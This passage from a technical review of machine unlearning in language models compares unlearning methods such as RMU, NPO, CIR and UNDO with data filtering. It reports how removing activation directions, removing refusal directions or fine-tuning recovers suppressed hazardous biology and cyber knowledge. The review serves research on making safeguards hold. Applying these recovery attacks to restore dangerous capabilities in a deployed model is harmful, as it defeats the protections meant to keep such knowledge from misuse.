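These are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues used the forgotten questions to choose the strength of the intervention. Each forget set also covered only two authors, with 20 questions about each. Building the vector this way requires the model from before unlearning, which someone with only the released weights wouldn't have. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the knowledge survived than that an outsider could recover it.

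### Comparing three ways to recover answers

The replication of the RMU analysis on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, described earlier, also included tests of three kinds of recovery on six unlearned versions of the model. Two of these versions, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, were trained with an extra term meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning. Another, IDK-AP, was trained to say that it doesn't know. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 73.2%, and on MMLU, which tests general knowledge.

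| Model | Before | Forget direction removed | Trained on school maths | General knowledge, before and after maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 65.3%, 59.4% |
| NPO | 27% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27% | No confirmed gain | 44.3% | 54.7%, 57.1% |
| GradDiff | 26% | No confirmed gain | 54.1% | 24.9%, 54.7% |
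| IDK-AP | 35% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3%, 41.1% |

The researcher found each forget direction with Arditi and Chughtai's method. The third recovery method, not shown in the table, removed the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If unlearning had only taught the model to refuse, this should have restored the answers. Only ILU-RMU allowed a clean test, because the other models had either stopped refusing already, refused for reasons that one direction didn't capture, or become too damaged to test. Removing the direction from ILU-RMU cut its refusals from 98% to 0%, but its biology score didn't rise measurably, so unlearning and refusal are separate mechanisms in at least that model.

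Removing the forget direction and training on maths affected the models differently. The extra term in ILU-RMU made training less effective, with a final score of 57.8% instead of 69.5%, but gave no protection against removing the direction, so a defence against retraining does not necessarily prevent linear recovery. For GradDiff, only training raised the score. But that training also raised the model's general knowledge by 30 points, so it probably repaired a broken model instead of reversing a specific edit.

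Removing a direction raised the NPO model's multiple-choice score more than training did, which would be surprising if the model had recovered usable knowledge. It wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so the higher score may reflect a change in which letter it preferred. When removing the direction changed the ILU-RMU model's choice, its written reasoning supported the correct answer only 47% of the time.

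### Where the edit must sit

Linear recovery works only if unlearning has changed many facts in the same way. Xiang and colleagues split the change in activations for question $i$ into a shared part and an individual part:

$$\Delta_i = g + \varepsilon_i$$

Subtracting the same vector from every question can cancel $g$ but not $\varepsilon_i$. If unlearning moves three questions by (5, 1), (5, −1) and (5, 0), the average is (5, 0), and subtracting it undoes nearly all of the change. If it moves them by (5, 0), (−5, 1) and (0, −1), the average is (0, 0), and subtracting it has no effect.

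Representation scrambling fits the first pattern because RMU pushes all forget text towards the same vector. Both RMU models in the comparison regained about 60% of their lost accuracy, and Łucki and colleagues had recovered all of it by allowing a separate direction for each layer. Xiang and colleagues' results suggest that gradient ascent also produces a large shared change when there is little to forget. This is close to the test proposed earlier, and it supports the idea that a shared shift hides forgotten facts.

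The shared change can occur at different depths in the model. RMU acts in the lower layers. In the models that Xiang and colleagues unlearned with DPO, activations kept almost the same direction through the first two thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply near the output. This suggests that the model still processes the question much as before and that unlearning mostly interferes with expressing the answer. Xiang and colleagues caution, however, that similar activations don't prove the model has retrieved the same facts. Linear recovery can reverse both kinds of edit, so its success is better evidence that the change is shared than of where it occurs.

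When only training recovers the lost knowledge, unlearning may have changed each fact separately or damaged the whole model. GradDiff seems to have damaged the model. IDK-AP is harder to explain, because neither removing a direction nor training on maths recovered even a fifth of its lost accuracy. Its knowledge may lie deeper, or maths problems may be the wrong data for recovering it. None of these experiments tested linear recovery on TAR or on pruned language models, so they don't show whether it would work on those two families.

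### How the strength of unlearning changes the result

Some of the apparent conflict between studies probably comes from how much each model had to forget. Xiang and colleagues removed two authors out of 200 and found that the edit acted mainly near the output. Kaleem removed 48 people out of 108, and NPO lowered the probability of the answers throughout the upper half of the network. The two experiments also differ in model size and type of fact, but a larger forget set makes training more likely to change the earlier layers. In an extreme case, Yi-6B could no longer write coherent text after 100 unlearning requests, so prompts and quantization recovered almost nothing.

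Unlearning can look more successful than it is when it also damages the model's other abilities. In *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025), Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues trained small adapters on a few pictures to restore image generators' unlearned ability to produce nudity. For a method called ESD, the share of test prompts that produced nudity rose from 20% to 68%. For another, SH, it stayed at 0%, but SH had also ruined ordinary pictures. SH scored 129 on a measure of distance from real photographs, compared with 17 for the original generator and 18 for ESD.

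Kaleem tried to control for damage by comparing models at the first point where they had forgotten enough without losing too much general ability. GradDiff never reached that point on either language model, and RMU reached it only on Qwen3, after Kaleem allowed it more training. NPO did too much general damage in its first attempt on Qwen3, so Kaleem relaxed the limit and ran it again. All three new runs met the looser limit, and one also met the original. Even in this unusually careful comparison, some of the difference between NPO and RMU may come from how strongly each had to be applied to make the model forget.

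## Which properties of the weight change predict recovery?

Recovery depends more on where unlearning changes the model than on how much it changes the weights. Changes last longest in the parts of a model that it barely uses when processing the attacker's data. Researchers have tried to predict recovery from three properties of the weight change: its overall size (distance), how well it targets weights that matter mainly for the forget data (selectivity), and which directions in activation space it affects (direction). Distance predicts recovery well in image classifiers but poorly in language models.

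### How far the weights move

In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then made it forget 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures. They chose atypical airplanes, which a network often gets wrong unless it has trained on them. A network recognises typical airplanes whether or not it trained on them, so those pictures reveal little about what it remembers.

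A network retrained without those 500 pictures recognised just under half of them. Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and representation rerouting, brought accuracy down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained each network on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100% in the unlearned networks, but stayed at about 50% in the retrained one. This training used none of the forgotten pictures, so the unlearned networks must still have held information learned from them.

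Recovery was somewhat weaker when the attack used new pictures instead of the retain set. This makes sense if training on retain data pulls the weights back toward their original values, because the original weights had already fitted those pictures.

To explain why some methods resisted better, Siddiqui and colleagues measured the L2 distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

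$$d = \lVert\theta_u-\theta_0\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{u,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

The networks that recovered most easily were those whose weights had moved only a short distance during unlearning. This is Euclidean distance, so changing one weight by 3 and another by 4 gives a distance of 5. Two methods that train on the retain set while shrinking the weights moved the weights farther, and the resulting networks resisted recovery better.

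Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to increase the distance. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then trains the network on the retain set to repair it. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than the existing methods. Weight Dist Reg also increased resistance when used as a second stage after SCRUB or representation rerouting, whereas TAR did not.

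The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures, so greater distance had a drawback. Distance may also not cause the resistance. Noise damages everything the network has learned, and the repair then rebuilds it from data that exclude the forget set, so distance may simply reflect how much the repair had to rebuild. The same doubt applies to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), which reports that the more strongly researchers perturbed language models' weights before repairing them, the better the models resisted relearning.

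### Barriers between two models

Two models can be far apart and still belong to the same region of low loss. Linear mode connectivity tests for this by blending their weights:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u$$

At $t=0$ the blend is the original model, and at $t=1$ it is the unlearned one. If the loss stays low along this whole line, the two models are linearly connected. If both models classify 95% of pictures correctly but the halfway blend classifies only 30% correctly, there is a barrier between them.

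Siddiqui and colleagues found no barrier between the original network and the one unlearned with SCRUB, but they did find one between the original and the retrained network, and for the methods that had some resistance. To create a barrier deliberately, they then trained the network so that the halfway blend had a high loss. This produced a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights only a little, and the network was less resistant than those trained for distance. They concluded that distance was the more reliable predictor.

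In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) applied similar tests to language models. As the weights moved along the line from an original model to its unlearned version, behaviour changed little for much of the way, then forgetting occurred over a short stretch. The model stopped reproducing text word for word before it lost the underlying knowledge. Weight changes of equal size along this line can therefore have very different effects.

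Cheng and Amiri also blended unlearned models with retrained ones. Except with NPO, most pairs weren't linearly connected when judged by how much they had forgotten, even if both models were equally useful on other tasks. But being linearly connected to a retrained model doesn't make an unlearned model equally robust. Chen and colleagues attacked a one-billion-parameter NPO model on TOFU, which Cheng and Amiri also used, with a mixture of forget and retain data. Its extraction strength rose by 0.205, compared with 0.007 for a model that had never seen the forget set.

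Models in the same low-loss region can also differ in privacy leakage. Cheng and Amiri connected two RMU models by a curved path. Ordinary forgetting scores hardly changed along the path, but a measure of privacy leakage, where 0 is best, ranged from −100 to +100.

Averaging models along such a path may help against weak attacks. Cheng and Amiri averaged five NPO models and found that the averaged model withstood training on general Wikipedia text better than a single NPO model. They attribute this to a smoother loss, as in sharpness-aware minimisation. They didn't report attacking the averaged model with forget data, which would be a harder test.

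### Which weights change

Two unlearning methods can move a language model's weights almost equally far but differ greatly in how much knowledge returns. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on the one-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO moved the weights by 0.75 and RMU by 0.77. The mixed attack then raised extraction strength by 0.205 for NPO and 0.637 for RMU. On the three-billion-parameter model, the distances were again almost equal (1.51 for NPO and 1.49 for RMU), and extraction strength rose by 0.198 for NPO and 0.700 for RMU.

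Random noise is a more extreme example. Chen and colleagues added noise to every feed-forward weight of Qwen2.5-14B, which moved the weights 404 units, nearly as far as their pruning method, FRP, moved them (443 units). Accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Training on retain data didn't raise it again, so the noisy model looked robust by both distance and recovery, although it had forgotten almost nothing. The test is somewhat unfair, because Siddiqui and colleagues proposed distance as a predictor for networks that had already forgotten, but it shows that distance can't be used alone.

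Chen and colleagues propose a different score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap. It uses FRP's forget importance $F$ and retain importance $R$, which compare how active each weight's input channel is on the two datasets. If $D$ is the list of squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, the score is:

$$\text{gap} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The cosine is close to 1 when the largest changes fall on the most important weights.

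The weight in the earlier FRP example has a forget importance of 1.2 and a retain importance of 0.13. If a second weight has these values reversed, changing only the first weight gives a gap of 0.99 − 0.11 = 0.88, while changing both equally gives 0.78 − 0.78 = 0. Doubling every change leaves the gap the same because the cosine does not depend on the overall size of the change.

Chen and colleagues compared the two predictors on 30 unlearned models, leaving out any that had collapsed. The table shows each predictor's rank correlation with the amount of recovery under the mixed attack. A value of −1 would mean that models with higher scores always recovered less, and 0 would mean no relationship.

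| Models | Distance | Alignment gap | Distance, without FRP | Alignment gap, without FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −0.56 | −0.92 | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion parameters | −0.17 | −0.72 | +0.13 | −0.71 |
| Both sizes | −0.36 | −0.78 | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The columns without FRP matter because Chen and colleagues designed FRP on the same principle as the score. Leaving FRP out hardly weakens the alignment gap but removes most of the correlation with distance.

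The score is much less useful for comparing dense methods, which change nearly every weight slightly. Their scores are all close to zero, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it separates these methods only coarsely. Their averages for the one-billion-parameter model actually go the wrong way:

| Method | Alignment gap (× 100) | Rise in extraction strength |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.000 | 0.205 |
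| Gradient ascent | 0.002 | 0.315 |
| GradDiff | 0.003 | 0.318 |
| RMU | 0.004 | 0.637 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.393 | 0.113 |
| FRP | 3.159 | 0.049 |

Among the four dense methods, a higher score goes with more recovery. The strong overall correlation must therefore come from the contrast between pruned and dense models, and from differences within each method, such as the size of the forget set. A developer can use the alignment gap to check whether a change is selective at all. Computing it takes about 25 seconds for the smaller model, compared with half an hour for the shortest attack. But it can't explain why NPO is harder to undo than RMU.

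### Which directions change

A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis first finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Xiao and colleagues call the leading directions dominant components and the rest minor components. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first few components account for most of the variance on forget text.

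To find out which components an attack restores, they compared activations before unlearning ($h_o$), after unlearning ($h_u$) and after the attack ($h_r$). For component $v_k$, the recovery ratio is:

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u-h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u-h_o)\cdot v_k}$$

If unlearning lowers the activation along a component from 10 to 2 and the attack raises it to 9, the attack has undone 7 of the 8 units, so the ratio is 0.875.

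Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and the attack often reversed more than 90% of the change along them. Changes along minor components lasted much better. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, both when they updated all the weights and when they updated only small adapter matrices.

They derive a formula that would explain it:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

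Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of attack steps, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the training set-up. Suppose $c$ is 0.1 and the attacker takes 5 steps. For a component with a variance of 10, the exponent is −5 and recovery is 99%. For one with a variance of 0.1, the exponent is −0.05 and recovery is 5%. The attacker would need 500 steps to restore the second component as fully as the first.

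The variance plays the role that curvature played in the earlier two-weight example. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) similarly derives an upper limit on relearning time that depends on the ratio of the highest to the lowest curvature on the forget data.

The formula relies on strong simplifications. Xiao and colleagues assume that the model's activations change in proportion to its weights, which is reasonable only for small changes. They also assume that the attacker's data vary along the same directions as the forget data. Their measurements support the predicted order of recovery, but not necessarily the exact curve.

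According to the formula, a patient attacker would eventually restore everything. Xiao and colleagues offer a second argument for why this might not happen when the attacker lacks the forgotten facts themselves. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation along a component that texts on the same topic have in common. For a batch of $B$ examples, the useful part of the gradient compared with the noise is roughly:

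$$\sqrt{\frac{B\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

With 16 examples, this is 12 when $\rho$ is 0.9 and only 0.4 when $\rho$ is 0.01. When training on related facts repairs a dominant component, the gradients from different facts point in similar directions and add up, but for a minor component they point in different directions and mostly cancel. An attacker who has the forgotten facts can train on them directly and doesn't need the gradients from related facts to align.

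Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, found the same overlap between unlearning and relearning in the weight updates. They took the leading directions of the activations on forget text and measured how much of the part of each update within those directions fell in the top 50. The share was 34% for an attacker training on forget data, 33% to 41% for the standard unlearning methods, and about 6% for their own method, RepSelect.

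### Keeping shared directions out of the update

Ordinary unlearning changes shared directions because related facts produce similar activations. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, made a small Llama model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France. By their measure, the update suppressed the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly as it suppressed the Paris fact.

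CIR removes the shared directions before computing each update. Sondej and Yang apply the following steps to each feed-forward block:

1. Collect the activations and output gradients on the forget set.
2. Find the average and the leading principal components of each.
3. Remove these directions from every activation and gradient.
4. Multiply the remaining gradients by the remaining activations to get the weight update.
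5. Find the components again after each pass through the forget set, because they drift.

They typically removed 24 common directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients. These directions probably carry general features of the text, so what remains should be more specific to the facts they want the model to unlearn.

A layer with three inputs and one output shows why this could prevent recovery. Suppose the France fact has activations of (10, 1, 0) and the Spain fact has (10, 0, 1), so they share the first input and each has one of its own. The developer lowers the output for France by 1.01, and the attacker then trains on Spain until the output for Spain is back to normal.

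| | Ordinary update | Update without the shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weights | (−0.1, −0.01, 0) | (0, −1.01, 0) |
| Length of the change | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| Change in France's output | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| Change in Spain's output | −1.00 | 0 |
| Change in France's output after training on Spain | −0.02 | −1.01 |

The ordinary update damages both facts through the shared input, so repairing the fact about Spain also repairs the one about France. The other update doesn't affect the fact about Spain, so the attacker has nothing to repair there. It is also ten times as long, because a change along a rarely used direction must be larger to have the same effect. This could explain why the distance the weights move sometimes predicts resistance to recovery without causing it.

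If unlearning is reversible because it damages shared features, unlearning that does no general damage should survive an attack. Sondej and Yang tested this by splitting each of 50 unlearning runs at the point where the loss on retain data had risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning usually undid the forgetting that came after that point but not before it. However, they chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold at which the pattern held, so the sharp division is partly a result of that choice.

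### Minor Component Unlearning

Xiao and colleagues apply the same idea to the unlearning loss instead of the weight update. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, removes the average and the leading components from the activations before calculating the loss, so training is less likely to change those components. They tested it on two losses, RMU and MLP breaking. Sondej and Yang had introduced MLP breaking to push the outputs of feed-forward blocks perpendicular to their original direction.

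The table gives results for the cyber questions of the reduced WMDP, with the held-out relearning test as the attack. The original model scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU, which measures general knowledge.

| Method | General knowledge before attack | Cyber before attack | Cyber after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + Minor Component Unlearning | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
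| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + both | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking + Minor Component Unlearning | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking + both | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + sharpness-aware minimisation | 65.3% | 26.2% | 28.5% |

Minor Component Unlearning on its own barely improves RMU, lowering the score after the attack by 0.7 points, but it lowers the score by another 7.2 points when added to CIR. A likely reason for the difference is that changing the loss only influences which directions training alters, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, while CIR filters the update itself. CIR also has the larger effect with MLP breaking, where it lowers the score by 18.6 points. The models trained with CIR kept nearly all of their general knowledge, so their resistance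 isn't due to collapse.

The last row gives mixed support to the case for minor components. Sharpness-aware minimisation did better than Minor Component Unlearning on the cyber questions, although it was designed to flatten the loss rather than to avoid particular directions. Minor Component Unlearning did better by 5 points on the biology questions and by 6 points on the dates in Years.

A control experiment provides more direct evidence that the choice of directions matters. Starting from MLP breaking with CIR, Xiao and colleagues tested removing three different sets of 32 directions from the loss. The cyber score after the attack was 37.2% with nothing removed, 31.6% without the leading directions, 36.9% without the next 32 components, and 37.6% without random directions. The models started from different scores, but in a separate comparison with starting scores matched at about 24%, Minor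 Component Unlearning still reduced the score after the attack from 38.9% to 32.6%.

Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on part of the forget set. The model with both methods reached 28.7% on the held-out cyber questions, while one unlearned with gradient ascent reached 58.6%. But an attacker who has the original model doesn't need to recover its knowledge, so this result is more informative about the mechanism than about security.

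Some of the remaining recovery on cyber questions may come from better guessing. Sondej and Yang looked at 28 questions, and the correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 on which the attack had raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven. By training on the attacker's questions, a model could learn to favour long answers without recalling anything about the held-out questions.

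### Rivals or parts of one explanation?

Distance, selectivity and direction are largely partial views of the same thing, which is how much of the change lies where the attack can't easily reach it. If Xiao and colleagues' formula holds, and unlearning moved the activations by $\delta_k$ along each component, the distance left after $T$ steps is:

$$\sqrt{\sum_k \delta_k^2\,e^{-2c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}}$$

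Before the attack, $T$ is 0 and this is the total distance. Suppose two methods each move the activations by 5, one along the component with a variance of 10 and the other along the component with a variance of 0.1. With the same constant and 5 steps as before, the first change shrinks to 0.03 and the second to 4.8. Distance therefore matters mostly along directions that the attack changes slowly.

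Selectivity fits the same explanation when the attacker has only retain data. Variance on the retain data is then what matters, and a high alignment gap means that the changed weights have input channels with relatively little retain activity. Sondej and colleagues arrived at a similar rule. RepSelect shrinks the leading directions of the update instead of removing them, and it originally found those directions on the forget set. In later tests, they got better results by finding them on the retain set and shrinking each one roughly in proportion to its variance there. On facts about famous people, one model's answer probability after the attack was 23.8% with directions from the retain set, compared with 37.5% when the same kind of shrinking was applied to directions from the forget set.

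They also justify the rule mathematically. Let $G$ be the gradient of the forget loss, and let $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how activations and output gradients vary on retain data. For a given amount of harm to the retain set, the most effective update is approximately:

$$\Delta W \propto \Sigma_g^{-1}\,G\,\Sigma_a^{-1}$$

The inverses shrink the update in directions where the retain data vary a lot. The rule is a way to forget with little damage, and it puts more of the update in directions that training on retain data would be slow to restore.

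Selectivity and direction can still conflict, because selectivity depends on a ratio between forget and retain data, while direction depends on the amount of variance. Sondej and colleagues found that variance along the leading directions of the forget text was 3.6 to 4.3 times as high on forget text as on retain text, but only 1.3 to 1.4 times as high along the lowest directions they analysed. They describe the leading directions as shared because these also contain much of the retain text's variance, so a developer guided by the amount of variance would avoid editing them. But the higher ratio makes the leading directions more specific to the forget set, so a developer guided by the ratio would edit them.

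An experiment could separate the explanations by sorting directions into four groups, according to whether their variance is high or low on forget text and on retain text. Researchers would unlearn the same facts by changing one group at a time, then attack each model with retain data, other forget facts, or both. Low-variance directions need longer changes to have the same effect, so researchers would need to run the experiment twice, once with changes of equal length and once with equal forgetting before the attack.

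If distance predicted recovery, weight changes of equal length would be equally hard to undo in all four groups. If the ratio predicted it, the group with high forget variance and low retain variance would be the hardest to undo under every attack. If the attacker's variance predicted it, that same group would be hard to undo by training on retain data but quick to undo by training on other forget facts.

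In the closest existing test, Sondej and colleagues restricted unlearning to one band of directions at a time, ranked by their strength in the forget gradient. Changes in the weaker bands generally produced more forgetting and less recovery. When the researchers made a Qwen model forget responses about animal abuse, changes in the stronger bands produced more forgetting at first, but the attack reversed more of it. The results suggest that the direction of a weight change predicts recovery better than how far the weights move. They are not conclusive, because the researchers set the strength of each change by a limit on general damage, so changes in the weaker bands may also have been longer.

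## Why do models built from fresh weights relearn more slowly?

Models built from random weights relearn slowly because they retain nothing from earlier training on the forgotten material. An unlearned model can give almost the same outputs as a model never trained on that material and still relearn it much faster. The best evidence comes from an experiment that trained two models with different starting weights to give the same outputs.

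### Two students of one oracle

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports this experiment for language and arithmetic. For language, the researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the forget set. They also trained an oracle of the same design on English alone.

They then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

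$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the student's. The divergence is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every token. If the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

The oracle was the teacher model for two student models, one initialized from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both trained on the same mixture of English and Korean text until their divergence from the oracle was close to zero. By then, both predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never been trained on it.

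Finally, the researchers trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and kept the attacker's best result at each point. The student that had started as the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. The gap appeared at every learning rate. It also appeared in the arithmetic version, in which a 300-million-parameter model kept addition and subtraction but forgot multiplication and division.

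The two students had the same architecture, teacher, training text and loss, and they ended with nearly the same outputs. Only their starting weights differed, so those weights must account for the difference in relearning speed. Matching an oracle's outputs, which is the goal of many unlearning methods, is therefore not enough to make unlearning last.

The experiment doesn't show why the old weights helped. The first student had also received more training overall, so it might have been quicker to learn any new language. Training both students on a language neither had seen would test this.

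### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who needs unlearning usually has no oracle to copy. The researchers therefore trained a randomly initialised student to copy an unlearned teacher, a method they call unlearn-and-distill. They made the teachers with GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to give every token the same probability on forget text.

The student trained on the original pretraining data. The Korean text could stay in because an unlearned teacher's outputs contain little useful information about Korean. The developer needed labelled examples only for the unlearning stage, and these made up less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Filtering would have required labels for all of it.

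All the distilled models relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic, probably because its teacher was poor. That teacher solved 62% of the problems it should still have been able to solve and 6.8% of those it should have forgotten, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

### How UNDO reduces the cost

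Unlearn-and-distill takes about as many training steps as the original pretraining. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) reduces this by damaging the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them, then using the undamaged version as the teacher for the repair. The student's starting weights are:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the unlearned weights and $N$ is random values like those normally used to initialize a model. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ scales the noise. When both are 1, the student starts from entirely random weights.

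Suppose one unlearned weight is 0.5, its random value is −0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1, as in most of the experiments.

| Mixing coefficient | Part from the old weight | Part from noise | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.004 | 0.396 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.012 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Despite the method's name, most of the change at these settings comes from shrinking the old weight. This is consistent with the experiments, where $\alpha$ had a large effect on resistance and $\beta$ had a small one.

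The student trains until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or has seen the pretraining data once. More damage makes relearning slower but takes longer to repair. The scale for resistance runs from 0 (the unlearned model) to 1 (a model retrained on filtered data). For example, if an attack raised forget accuracy to 80% in the unlearned model, 20% in the retrained one and 35% in the UNDO model, UNDO would score (80 − 35)/(80 − 20), or 0.75.

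In the language test, resistance rose roughly in proportion to compute, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 had a noticeable effect. In the arithmetic test, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55 to have one. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the retrained model with 60% to 80% of the compute. This figure is based on training steps, so it excludes the compute used to run the teacher.

UNDO did less well on WMDP. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, it produced Gemma-2-2B models that resisted relearning better than their RMU and MaxEnt teachers but scored 4.88 points lower on MMLU on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge, so UNDO had no clear advantage.

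The researchers attribute this to too little repair. They distilled Gemma on 300 million tokens, 0.015% as many as Google had used to pretrain it. In the smaller tests, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 had required 20% to 35% of the pretraining data. When they tried 0.6 on Gemma, it scored only 25% on MMLU after repair, the same as guessing. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have repeated the distillation experiments on a larger model with enough data to test it. The larger experiments have used filtering instead.

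### Deep Ignorance

Filtering keeps the unwanted knowledge out of the weights from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to hazardous biology. They filtered the data in two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from WMDP's biology forget documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data.
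2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed for training. In the stricter of their two versions, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the term list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training run and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They found no loss of general ability on standard benchmarks.

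They then trained the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text from WMDP's forget set. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences, which were representation rerouting with and without extra training against disturbances to the model's activations. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid representation rerouting but didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores.

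The figure of 10,000 steps depends heavily on the attacker's data. In the earlier step-count comparison, training on WMDP questions instead of scientific text took only 126 steps to reach the 60% target at the highest learning rate. But a model trained on questions can learn shortcuts as well as facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. For their own multiple-choice test, they kept only 868 questions, removing those that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. The 126-step result may overstate how much biology the model learned, but it still shows that a model won't always take 10,000 steps to relearn.

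Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding representation rerouting prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who also fine-tuned the model.

Filtering seems less suited to behaviour that doesn't require precise knowledge. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific facts because a model learns each one from a small share of its training documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without any particular document.

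### Newer tests of filtering

Later studies confirm that filtered models relearn more slowly than unlearned ones, but the advantage varies. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole medical documents from the training data with removing only the medical tokens inside documents.

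Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford then measured how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much as a model unlearned with RMU, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. Document filtering therefore had a much smaller advantage over unlearning here than in *Deep Ignorance*.

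In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar attack and also tested gradient ascent during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step on some of the medical documents their filter had removed. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss.

| Method | 113M parameters | 521M parameters | 1.03B parameters |
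|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is far too little to teach a model medicine. The document-filtered model probably reached the target partly by learning how medical papers are written, since that also lowers the loss. The 100,000 tokens are therefore hard to compare with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested knowledge with questions.

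The last row also complicates the idea that an oracle sets the limit on how slowly a model can relearn. At the largest size, the model trained with both filtering and gradient ascent needed 20 times as much text to relearn as the model trained with filtering alone, with little change in general loss. However, the filtered model wasn't a perfect oracle, because its training data could contain medical text that the filter missed. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their method reduces the remaining knowledge or changes how the model organises it.

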